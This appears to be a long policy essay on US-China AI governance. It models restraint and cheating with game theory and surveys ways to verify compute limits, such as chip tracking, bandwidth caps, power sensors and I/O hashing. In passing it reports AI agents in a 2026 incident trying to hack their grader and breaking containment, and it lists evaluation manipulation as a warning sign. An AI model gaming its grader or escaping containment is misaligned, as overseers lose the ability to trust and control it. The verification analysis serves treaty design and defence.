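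This leaves room for some agreements. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to China's account of the leaders' meeting, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. The administration also accepts some government control. In June it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew one of them from public use until the government relented. Trump seems to object mainly to rules that other countries could use to hold America back.

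David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the fullest argument. In June he put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and warned that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, could end it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He argued that models would be held up awaiting approval while Chinese developers, free of the same constraints, caught up. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, he wrote that the "rest of the world won't play by our rules" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*).

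Sacks also fears concentrated power. A large company can afford lawyers and months of testing, but a new one may not survive them. Fewer companies would then control the technology, in close partnership with the officials who license them. In Kahn's account, Sacks contrasts Amodei, who supposedly finds frontier AI too powerful to distribute, with those who find it "too powerful to centralize". A global regulator would centralise power further. People who disliked a national agency's decisions could vote for a new government or move their company abroad, but they couldn't escape a worldwide rule by moving.

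Sacks argues that lawsuits and market pressure already discipline AI developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In September he demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI stop seeking both permission to "form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. Liability has an advantage over a treaty because courts judge harm that has already happened, so nobody has to predict which capabilities will be dangerous. The EU will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was negligent.

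Three further worries do not depend on the race with China:

**Sovereignty.** A legislature can repeal its own AI law after an election, but a treaty may bind later governments and give foreign officials a say over domestic companies. Smaller countries may see this differently because the June restrictions showed that Washington could already decide whether they had access to American models. Britain began studying the effects of losing that access after the restrictions. A treaty could guarantee smaller countries' access, or it could make the two leading countries' control permanent.

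Safeguards block useful work as well as harmful work. When Hugging Face tried to trace the July attack, safeguards on American models stopped it from using them, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*). If every country had required the same safeguards, the investigators might have had no suitable model. A good rule would let vetted defenders use less restricted versions, though someone would have to vet those defenders quickly during an attack.

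A detailed treaty written now would turn scientists' present guesses into law. Sheehan observes that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. California's experience supports this worry, since the definition of a serious incident that its legislators wrote in 2025 did not cover the most alarming incident of 2026. But waiting for certainty could also do harm, because the first clear proof of danger may be a disaster.

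### Testing the case against global rules

Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against regulation than Sacks suggests. The United States had no mandatory federal approval process when the model was released, so such a process cannot have shrunk the American lead. China already required its developers to register and test their models, and Sheehan finds that this did not dramatically slow innovation. China's example shows that a country can impose mandatory tests and stay competitive, but its rules have mostly concerned the content AI produces for the public, and a cap on training would burden developers far more.

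How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how long the review takes. Suppose the government reviewed each American model for 30 days before release while the developer kept working on the next one. A lead of six to nine months in released models would shrink by one month in total, because the delays would not accumulate. A six-month review would eliminate most or all of the lead. Sacks's warning is therefore a strong argument against a slow or understaffed agency, but a much weaker one against a quick review with a deadline.

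The value of the lead is harder to settle. The best example is Anthropic's Mythos model. The company announced in April that the model could find previously unknown weaknesses in software. It kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries, so that they could repair their systems. The lead of a few months was valuable because these organisations used it for defence. If a less careful developer had reached that ability first, attackers might have had it before defenders did.

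A lead that each side uses only to stay ahead gives much less protection. Goldstein warns that the American advantage may be "evanescent" because it rests mainly on access to computing power, which China is determined to match. The lead may even help China catch up. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recounts that after Kimi K3, officials and experts in Washington argued over whether Chinese developers had distilled American models. If they had, part of each American advance would soon have reached China, and racing harder would have gained less time than its supporters expected. Bauschard also asks how a small lead would become military domination, and that question remains open. Recursive self-improvement might produce a sudden jump that would make this possible, but anyone who expects such a jump also has reason to fear losing control of it.

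Whether rules protect incumbents, as Sacks fears, depends on the rules, and Amodei's would exempt small companies. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, although opening a restaurant takes far less money than competing with the leading AI companies. Sacks's concern applies better to the halt in MIRI's agreement, which would keep more powerful competitors off the market and so protect whichever companies were leading when it began, for as long as it lasted.

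Voluntary restraint and liability look weakest against the largest risks. According to a commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Sacks would deny the companies the antitrust waiver that could resolve those concerns. Liability can make a developer pay for a hacked server, but it deters much less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. No lawsuit would be possible after a catastrophe on the scale that MIRI fears, because nobody would survive it.

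Some opponents of a treaty could change their minds, because their case rests partly on facts. The claim that only America would slow down would be weaker if China committed to equal limits, with checks that American intelligence agencies trusted, or if developers under mandatory testing kept pace with those without it. An accident too large for any company to compensate would weaken the case for relying on liability. The evidence could also favor the opponents. If American developers fell behind after accepting mandatory reviews, while unregulated rivals advanced without serious accidents, Sacks's position would become much stronger. People who reject foreign authority over their country on principle would probably oppose a treaty whatever the evidence, but they might accept identical national laws that each legislature could repeal.

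## Would either side hold back if the other did?

Sacks expects China to press ahead if American developers slow down, and many Chinese analysts expect the same of the Americans. Both could be right even if both governments fear the technology. Two small calculations show how this can happen, one in which each country wants restraint but doubts the other, and one in which each would cheat even if it trusted its rival completely.

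### When both countries prefer restraint

Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back frontier development or race. Each number is how good an outcome is for a country, on an arbitrary scale.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6 for each | −6 for the United States, 4 for China |
| **United States races** | 4 for the United States, −6 for China | 2 for each |

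Both governments like joint restraint best here. Winning the race is worth only 4 because the winner might still lose control of its own systems. Holding back alone is worst, since the danger remains and the rival takes the lead. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, then:

**value of holding back = 6p − 6(1 − p) = 12p − 6**

**value of racing = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2**

Holding back is better when 12p − 6 is greater than 2p + 2, which means *p* must be greater than 0.8. A government therefore needs to be more than 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back. At 70 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 3.4, so two governments with that much confidence in each other would both race. Each would get 2 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back.

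Game theorists call this an assurance game. Better information can solve the problem, because a government that becomes sure its rival will hold back has no reason to race. Making it less harmful to hold back alone also helps. If that outcome were worth 0 instead of −6, each government would need to be only 50 percent confident that the other would hold back.

### When each country would rather cheat

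Now suppose that racing in secret while the other country holds back is worth 10, because a hidden project could bring a decisive military or economic lead. A government that is certain its rival will hold back gets 10 from racing in secret and 6 from holding back too, so it races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assuring each government that the other will hold back does not solve it, because each would still gain by racing.

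Detection can. If the other country discovers the project, it starts racing again and both get 2. With *d* as the chance of detection:

**value of cheating = 10(1 − d) + 2d = 10 − 8d**

Keeping the agreement is worth 6, so cheating is the worse choice when 10 − 8*d* is less than 6, meaning that *d*, the probability of detection, is above 0.5. The temptation to cheat is strong when detection is unlikely, as it was for the Soviet Union, which secretly developed biological weapons under a ban that had no inspectors.

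The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the stakes. The next table shows how high the chance of detection must be when cheating is worth more, or when penalties such as sanctions make getting caught worse.

| Value to a cheater of being discovered | Secret success worth 10 | Secret success worth 30 | Secret success worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the race resumes) | 50% | 86% | 96% |
| −6 (moderate penalty) | 25% | 67% | 89% |
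| −30 (severe penalty) | 10% | 40% | 72% |

Penalties work well against cheating for a modest gain, but much less well against a government that expects a hidden project to decide the whole contest. Such a government might also expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out.

### What the numbers leave out

No government could write down its own payoffs, because they reflect beliefs about danger and advantage that differ between a finance ministry and an army and can change after an accident. An official who accepts MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would kill its builders would put the value of winning far below zero and have no temptation to cheat. One who expects a controllable superweapon would put it far above 10. Much of the disagreement about whether China would cheat therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

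Neither country is a single player. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that American AI companies face "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" among themselves. His description fits the assurance game better, since he thinks each company wants some assurance that its rival would not take advantage of a slowdown. But he also points to pressure from investors. AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint, and spending on AI may reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year. A president who wanted a slowdown would have to consider this pressure as well as China.

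Detection can also produce false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest country one year in ten, and the agreement then collapsed, restraint would be worth 5.6 instead of 6. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 50 to 55 percent.

### How far apart the two countries are

The examples give both countries the same payoffs, but the United States is ahead in AI. Every frontier model from 2023 to about December 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, a research group, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

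Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between the two countries' best models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7 percent, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The Epoch AI and Stanford findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI measured time and Stanford measured scores. As models from both countries approach the maximum score on a test, their scores converge, even if one country still reaches each new level months after the other.

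Moonshot's Kimi K3 allowed a more recent comparison in July 2026. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). An independent index ranked it third, behind those two. Less than two months later, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Together with Amodei's and Sacks's estimates, these figures suggest a US lead of between four months and a year.

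This gap gives each country a different reason to refuse a halt. The United States could lose its whole lead by holding back alone for a few months, while China would have to stop while it was behind. If Chinese leaders valued joint restraint at 4.5 instead of 6 because it would freeze their country in second place, they would need to be 94 percent confident that the Americans would hold back. At any value below 4, they would race even if they were certain of American restraint. Pacing should be easier for China to accept than a halt, provided the terms let its developers keep catching up, but many Americans want to prevent that.

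### American fears and the distillation dispute

In July 2026, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026)). A president who believes this has reason to value winning very highly, as in the prisoner's dilemma. American officials also fear that Chinese companies are taking away the US lead by copying.

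In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, after OpenAI and Anthropic complained about several Chinese companies (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In a detailed advisory in September, three security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024 (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026)). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say companies reached the models through grey-market middlemen known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

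The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but consider it the core of these companies' strategy. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. It pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

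How much distillation has helped China is less certain than the advisory suggests. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

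The dates favour the second view in at least one case. The agencies found that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, just over five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A model of that size takes a long time to build, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions.

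If the American accusation is right and distillation is the core of Chinese development, an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be fewer new abilities to copy. Chinese developers might draw level but would find it hard to pull ahead, so if Washington believes its accusation, it has less reason to fear being overtaken during a pause. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If the two people who spoke to Reuters are right, however, Chinese developers could keep advancing without an American model to learn from.

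Distillation breaks American companies' terms of use, but no agreement between the two governments forbids it. The practice shows that some Chinese companies will evade a rule when doing so is easy, which is a good reason to insist on checks. It is weaker evidence about how China's leaders would treat a treaty they had signed. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

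Military use makes the dispute worse. Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). On the American side, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies to put AI on classified networks. It also cites a report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Each country can see the other's civilian models as part of its armed forces.

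### Chinese suspicions of a slowdown

Chinese observers often see the same people calling for restraint and for restrictions on chips. In his September essay, Amodei asked for slower development of frontier AI and for continued export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea that computing power is a strategic chokepoint partly to AI alignment circles, whose members worried about safety. An official in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether a treaty that counted chips would prevent accidents or keep China behind.

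*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, quotes Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, as saying that leading American companies wanted to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University expected audits and tests to slow later entrants more than the leaders. The article also listed Anthropic's contracts for computing power, including more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, as a sign that the company did not intend to slow down. Anthropic signed those contracts before it decided in November to delay a training run, which weakens the charge a little. When reporters asked about Amodei's views, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering".

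Scholars at Tsinghua University share some of these suspicions but favour cooperation. Dong Ting argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that terms such as "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". Dong nevertheless wants Chinese and American scientists to design joint tests, and rejects the idea that trust must come first, since Cold War arms control did not wait for it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, thinks the two countries' real choice is where to cooperate, not whether to.

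Staff at Fudan's research office are more sceptical. They argue that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and that AI would advance several generations while governments negotiated a pause. But they also object that a pause run by companies would have no state enforcement and no independent body to verify it. A treaty could supply both, so this objection to Anthropic's proposal is also an argument for something more binding.

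Public opinion may also affect the two governments differently. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. American politicians could therefore find more public support for restraint than Chinese leaders could. But people who like AI products may still want limits on the most dangerous systems, and the poll was taken before the accidents of 2026.

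The assurance game seems to fit narrow dangers. Neither government gains when an agent escapes from a laboratory or a terrorist learns to make a pathogen, so each has good reason to take precautions if the other does. The prisoner's dilemma better fits limits on general capability, at least while American leaders talk about winning and Chinese experts suspect that a slowdown would keep their country in second place. Official speeches can't show which game a government is playing, because one that wanted joint restraint and one that planned to cheat would both promise to keep AI under human control.

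### A pact that does not depend on trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement for governments that expect to be deceived. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard who used to head Israel's authority against money laundering, would not set a permanent speed limit. The two countries would instead agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appeared. The signs could include:

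- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

The proposal responds to both kinds of mistrust. Neither country gives up anything until the danger is visible, which makes the treaty easier to sign. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, but wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that compliance is the rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each side's decision depends on how likely cheating is to be detected and how severe the consequences would be.

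Choosing the levels would be difficult because some of the signs have arguably appeared already. By May 2026, Anthropic's models were writing over 80 percent of the code merged at the company, up from single digits before early 2025. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack their grader. Negotiators would have to either slow development immediately or set the levels higher than anything seen so far, and companies would lobby for the higher levels.

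Most of the warning signs also appear first inside a laboratory, where a developer would have the same reason to run weak tests as under coordinated pausing. Outsiders can estimate computing power without the company's help, but checking the other signs would require evaluators whom both governments trusted. Wagman recognises that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states.

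### Small reciprocal steps

Governments can also build confidence gradually. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that they begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, lists of critical infrastructure that neither side should attack, and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved three weeks later is a step of this kind. Bessent proposed it because he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

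Smaller steps do not automatically require less trust. If every payoff in the assurance game shrank to a tenth of its size, each government would still need 80 percent confidence. What helps is finding out quickly what the other side did. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and a country that finds its rival racing starts racing too. The confidence each government needs at the start then depends on how soon it can see the other's conduct:

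| Time until each country sees the other's conduct | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 80% |
| Six months | 57% |
| Three months | 36% |
| One month | 15% |

A government that wrongly trusted the other side for a month would lose little, so even a suspicious one could risk holding back. This would not be true if the other side could gain a decisive lead from a month of secret recursive self-improvement.

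Steps can also raise confidence that a rival is sincere, if a sincere government is more likely to take them than an insincere one. If a government starts out 50 percent confident, and thinks a sincere rival is twice as likely as an insincere one to take a certain step, seeing that step should raise its confidence to 67 percent. A second such step would raise it to 80 percent. A speech about human control should not change its confidence, because either kind of rival would give one.

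President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. Each could detect the others' explosions from far away. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much harder to observe from Beijing, so it does little to reassure China unless evaluators the Chinese trust can confirm it.

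Hostile steps have the opposite effect, and both countries have taken several. Xiao lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and a Chinese vulnerability database's claim that Anthropic's Claude contained a backdoor. After that claim, Alibaba banned internal use of Claude. In September, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. The limits may have been justified on other grounds, but they would probably have made a Chinese official who was unsure of American intentions even less sure.

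### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that pacts or gradual steps can produce binding limits under present conditions, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international constraints because it can regulate its own industry whenever it likes, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Rapid progress may become possible only when an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging.

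Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis by putting in place treaty texts, red lines, safety institutes with the authority to respond, methods of shutting models down and private channels between experts. They cite precedents including the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new international rules for banks, and the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl. They also warn that the opportunity created by a crisis soon passes as attention moves elsewhere.

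A crisis could change both governments' incentives. If an accident convinced them that whoever won the race alone would probably lose control of its AI, each could come to prefer joint restraint to racing in secret. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. But a crisis could also speed up the race.

The Hugging Face break-in, four months after the paper appeared in March 2026, frightened AI companies and helped produce appeals from national leaders and the plan for an incident channel, but it did not produce binding limits. Supporters of Chatham House's view could reply that the break-in did too little damage to count as a crisis. They would then be hoping for something nobody can arrange, an accident serious enough to change policy but still possible to recover from.

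Chernobyl is also a better precedent for agreeing on warnings than for agreeing on limits. Five months after the accident, governments adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents to each other and providing help. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their power plants, followed only in 1994 and relies on reports and peer review instead of penalties. After an AI disaster, governments might agree on warnings within months but take years to agree on training limits.

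Chatham House recommends drafting texts now and leaving enforcement and burden-sharing for later, which would make it easier to begin. If the two countries are in an assurance game, an incomplete text could still help them coordinate. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, compliance is worthwhile only with enforcement, so a treaty without it would hold only while both governments were still frightened.

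## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

A government's chance of getting caught breaking a treaty depends on what foreign inspectors can see. Showing them everything would make cheating very difficult, but few governments would agree to it. A rival that copied a frontier model's weights would gain the result of the whole training effort, and some data centres also serve armed forces and intelligence agencies.

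*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys tools that two countries that distrust each other could use to check compliance. The three main goals are finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not running a large training job, and proving that test results are genuine. The survey assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on the forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. It finds that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who may walk through a data centre and read its code could start almost at once, whereas most tools that would answer one question and keep everything else secret need years of development.

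### Finding the chips

The simplest method relies on inspectors and records. Each country declares its data centres and lists the AI chips in them by serial number in a registry. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. Owners report every sale or transfer to the registry. The inspectors learn how many chips a country has and where they are, but not what the chips are computing.

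Sampling saves a great deal of counting. If *f* is the share of listed chips that are missing and *n* is the number checked, then:

**chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95 percent chance of discovering the loss. But they would need to check about 17,000 to have the same chance of discovering that 16 were missing from a site with 100,000.

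New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types. Each firm in the supply chain would record what it received, what it passed on and to whom. These records would reveal customers and sales volumes, which companies usually keep private. Tracking could fail if chips disappeared between two firms or a factory stayed outside the treaty. However, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

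Chips already sold are a larger gap. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary owners who use them lawfully, but a government could have gathered some in secret.

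Inspectors can use satellites to look for undeclared sites without the host country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

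Electricity records can help reveal data centres of similar sizes, because a data centre draws steady power day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a cheating government might control the utility that keeps the records. *How to Catch a GPU* says a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Its estimates are based on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

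Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The inspector learns only the general area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's key, because another device could then answer in its place. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, assesses the same idea as a way to enforce American export controls. A treaty body might therefore be able to adopt a system that one government had already built, provided the other government trusted it.

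### How many hidden chips would matter

A treaty can tolerate some undeclared chips if they are too few to break its limits in a useful time. The halt agreement exempts groups of up to 16 H100s from monitoring and prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that speed, the smallest illegal run would take:

**10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years**

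The agreement's own figure of up to two years implies that the chips work about two and a half times as fast, which they can approach with less precise arithmetic. In either case, more chips shorten the time in proportion. The next table uses the slower speed and includes the higher limits from other proposals:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
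|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 chips. Such a cluster could exceed the halt agreement's limit within a month, but it would need most of a century to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to verify, which is a serious drawback. Inspectors could enforce a high limit well, but it would let developers lawfully train models more dangerous than today's.

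Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate assumed for the halt agreement. Sixteen hidden chips would need five years to produce the equivalent of today's 10²⁴-FLOP model if they started now. They would need about 20 months if they started in a year, less than seven months if they started in two years and about ten weeks if they started in three. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, one year's progress would cut the five years to one month.

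To keep the same ability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit at the same pace, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²³ after two. After roughly four years it would reach 10²², below which the agreement now requires no approval. The 16-chip exemption would have to shrink too. To preserve a five-year margin, the parties could exempt only five chips after one year, one after two years and none after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips in offices and universities. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to become unworkable as limits fall.

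### Checking what known chips are doing

When inspectors know where the chips are, the surest way to rule out a forbidden training run is to switch the chips off and watch the electricity meter. This exposes no secrets, but it also cuts off everyone who uses existing models. Other methods are meant to let lawful work continue.

One method limits the links between chips. During training, chips must keep sharing corrections to the model, whereas chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between groups. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. A group in which every chip produces 2,000 tokens per second sends out about one megabyte of text per second. If links between groups were capped at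 that rate, sharing a single set would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of sets.

Inspectors would have to examine the wiring and monitor it with cameras, but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods because it could use existing equipment. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Tight limits could also block lawful services that send images or video. A group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, so a treaty with that limit would need smaller groups or additional checks.

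Inspectors could also repeat some of an operator's work. The operator logs every job, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose short segments of these jobs at random, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns them and reports only whether the results match. By the formula for missing chips, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, however large the operator's data centre is.

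The operator must then show that the unexplained computing time is too little for an illegal run. In 30 days, 100,000 chips working at the speed assumed above perform about 10²⁶ operations. The operator would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Legitimate work is harder to account for because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run calculated to need 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

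The greatest obstacle is the trusted data centre, since the operator must send it code and weights. The two governments would have to agree that its hardware contained no back doors, and it would be an obvious target for spies. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to collect the evidence without any chip that both sides must trust:

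1. A device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world turns the passing data into hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes but cannot be turned back into the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking.
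3. If the inspector later questions a record, the operator sends the original data to a secure facility. If the operator has altered the data, it no longer matches its hash.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They had not yet tested the full design in hardware when the paper appeared in June 2026. The design's largest remaining weakness is that an AI model's answers vary slightly even for the same question, and an operator could hide information in the variation. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The device cannot prevent secret work inside the building. It can only make the results harder to get out, provided the building has no other connection to the outside.

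The secure facility would still have to run the checks. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, says it is building a pilot system for rerunning declared work (*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*). It wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while weights, training data and customer data stay private.

Electricity use, measured outside the chip, can indicate what kind of work the chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier using the sensor's readings distinguished training from answering questions and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models the researchers had not used to build it.

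In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that first recorded GPU supply current during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 periods of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are encouraging, but Kimpson used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Software could filter out most of them, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once. A more serious problem is that the inspector must make the first recording on the operator's own chips. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without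 raising any alarm.

Estimating how much computing took place from electricity use is harder still. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the energy needed for a calculation depends partly on the operator's choices. In the worst case, power readings from Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity for its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. When the inspector could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent in the most restricted case.

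Even if 5.9 percent held for a data centre with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, inspectors could not rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP every two days, though a hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than five years. Power sensors therefore look much more useful for flagging suspicious activity than for measuring computation, especially under a low limit.

Engineers could eventually put a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could count operations or compare the chip's memory with the declared job, then report to inspectors only whether the operator had complied. Scher and Thiergart think some versions could be added to existing chips.

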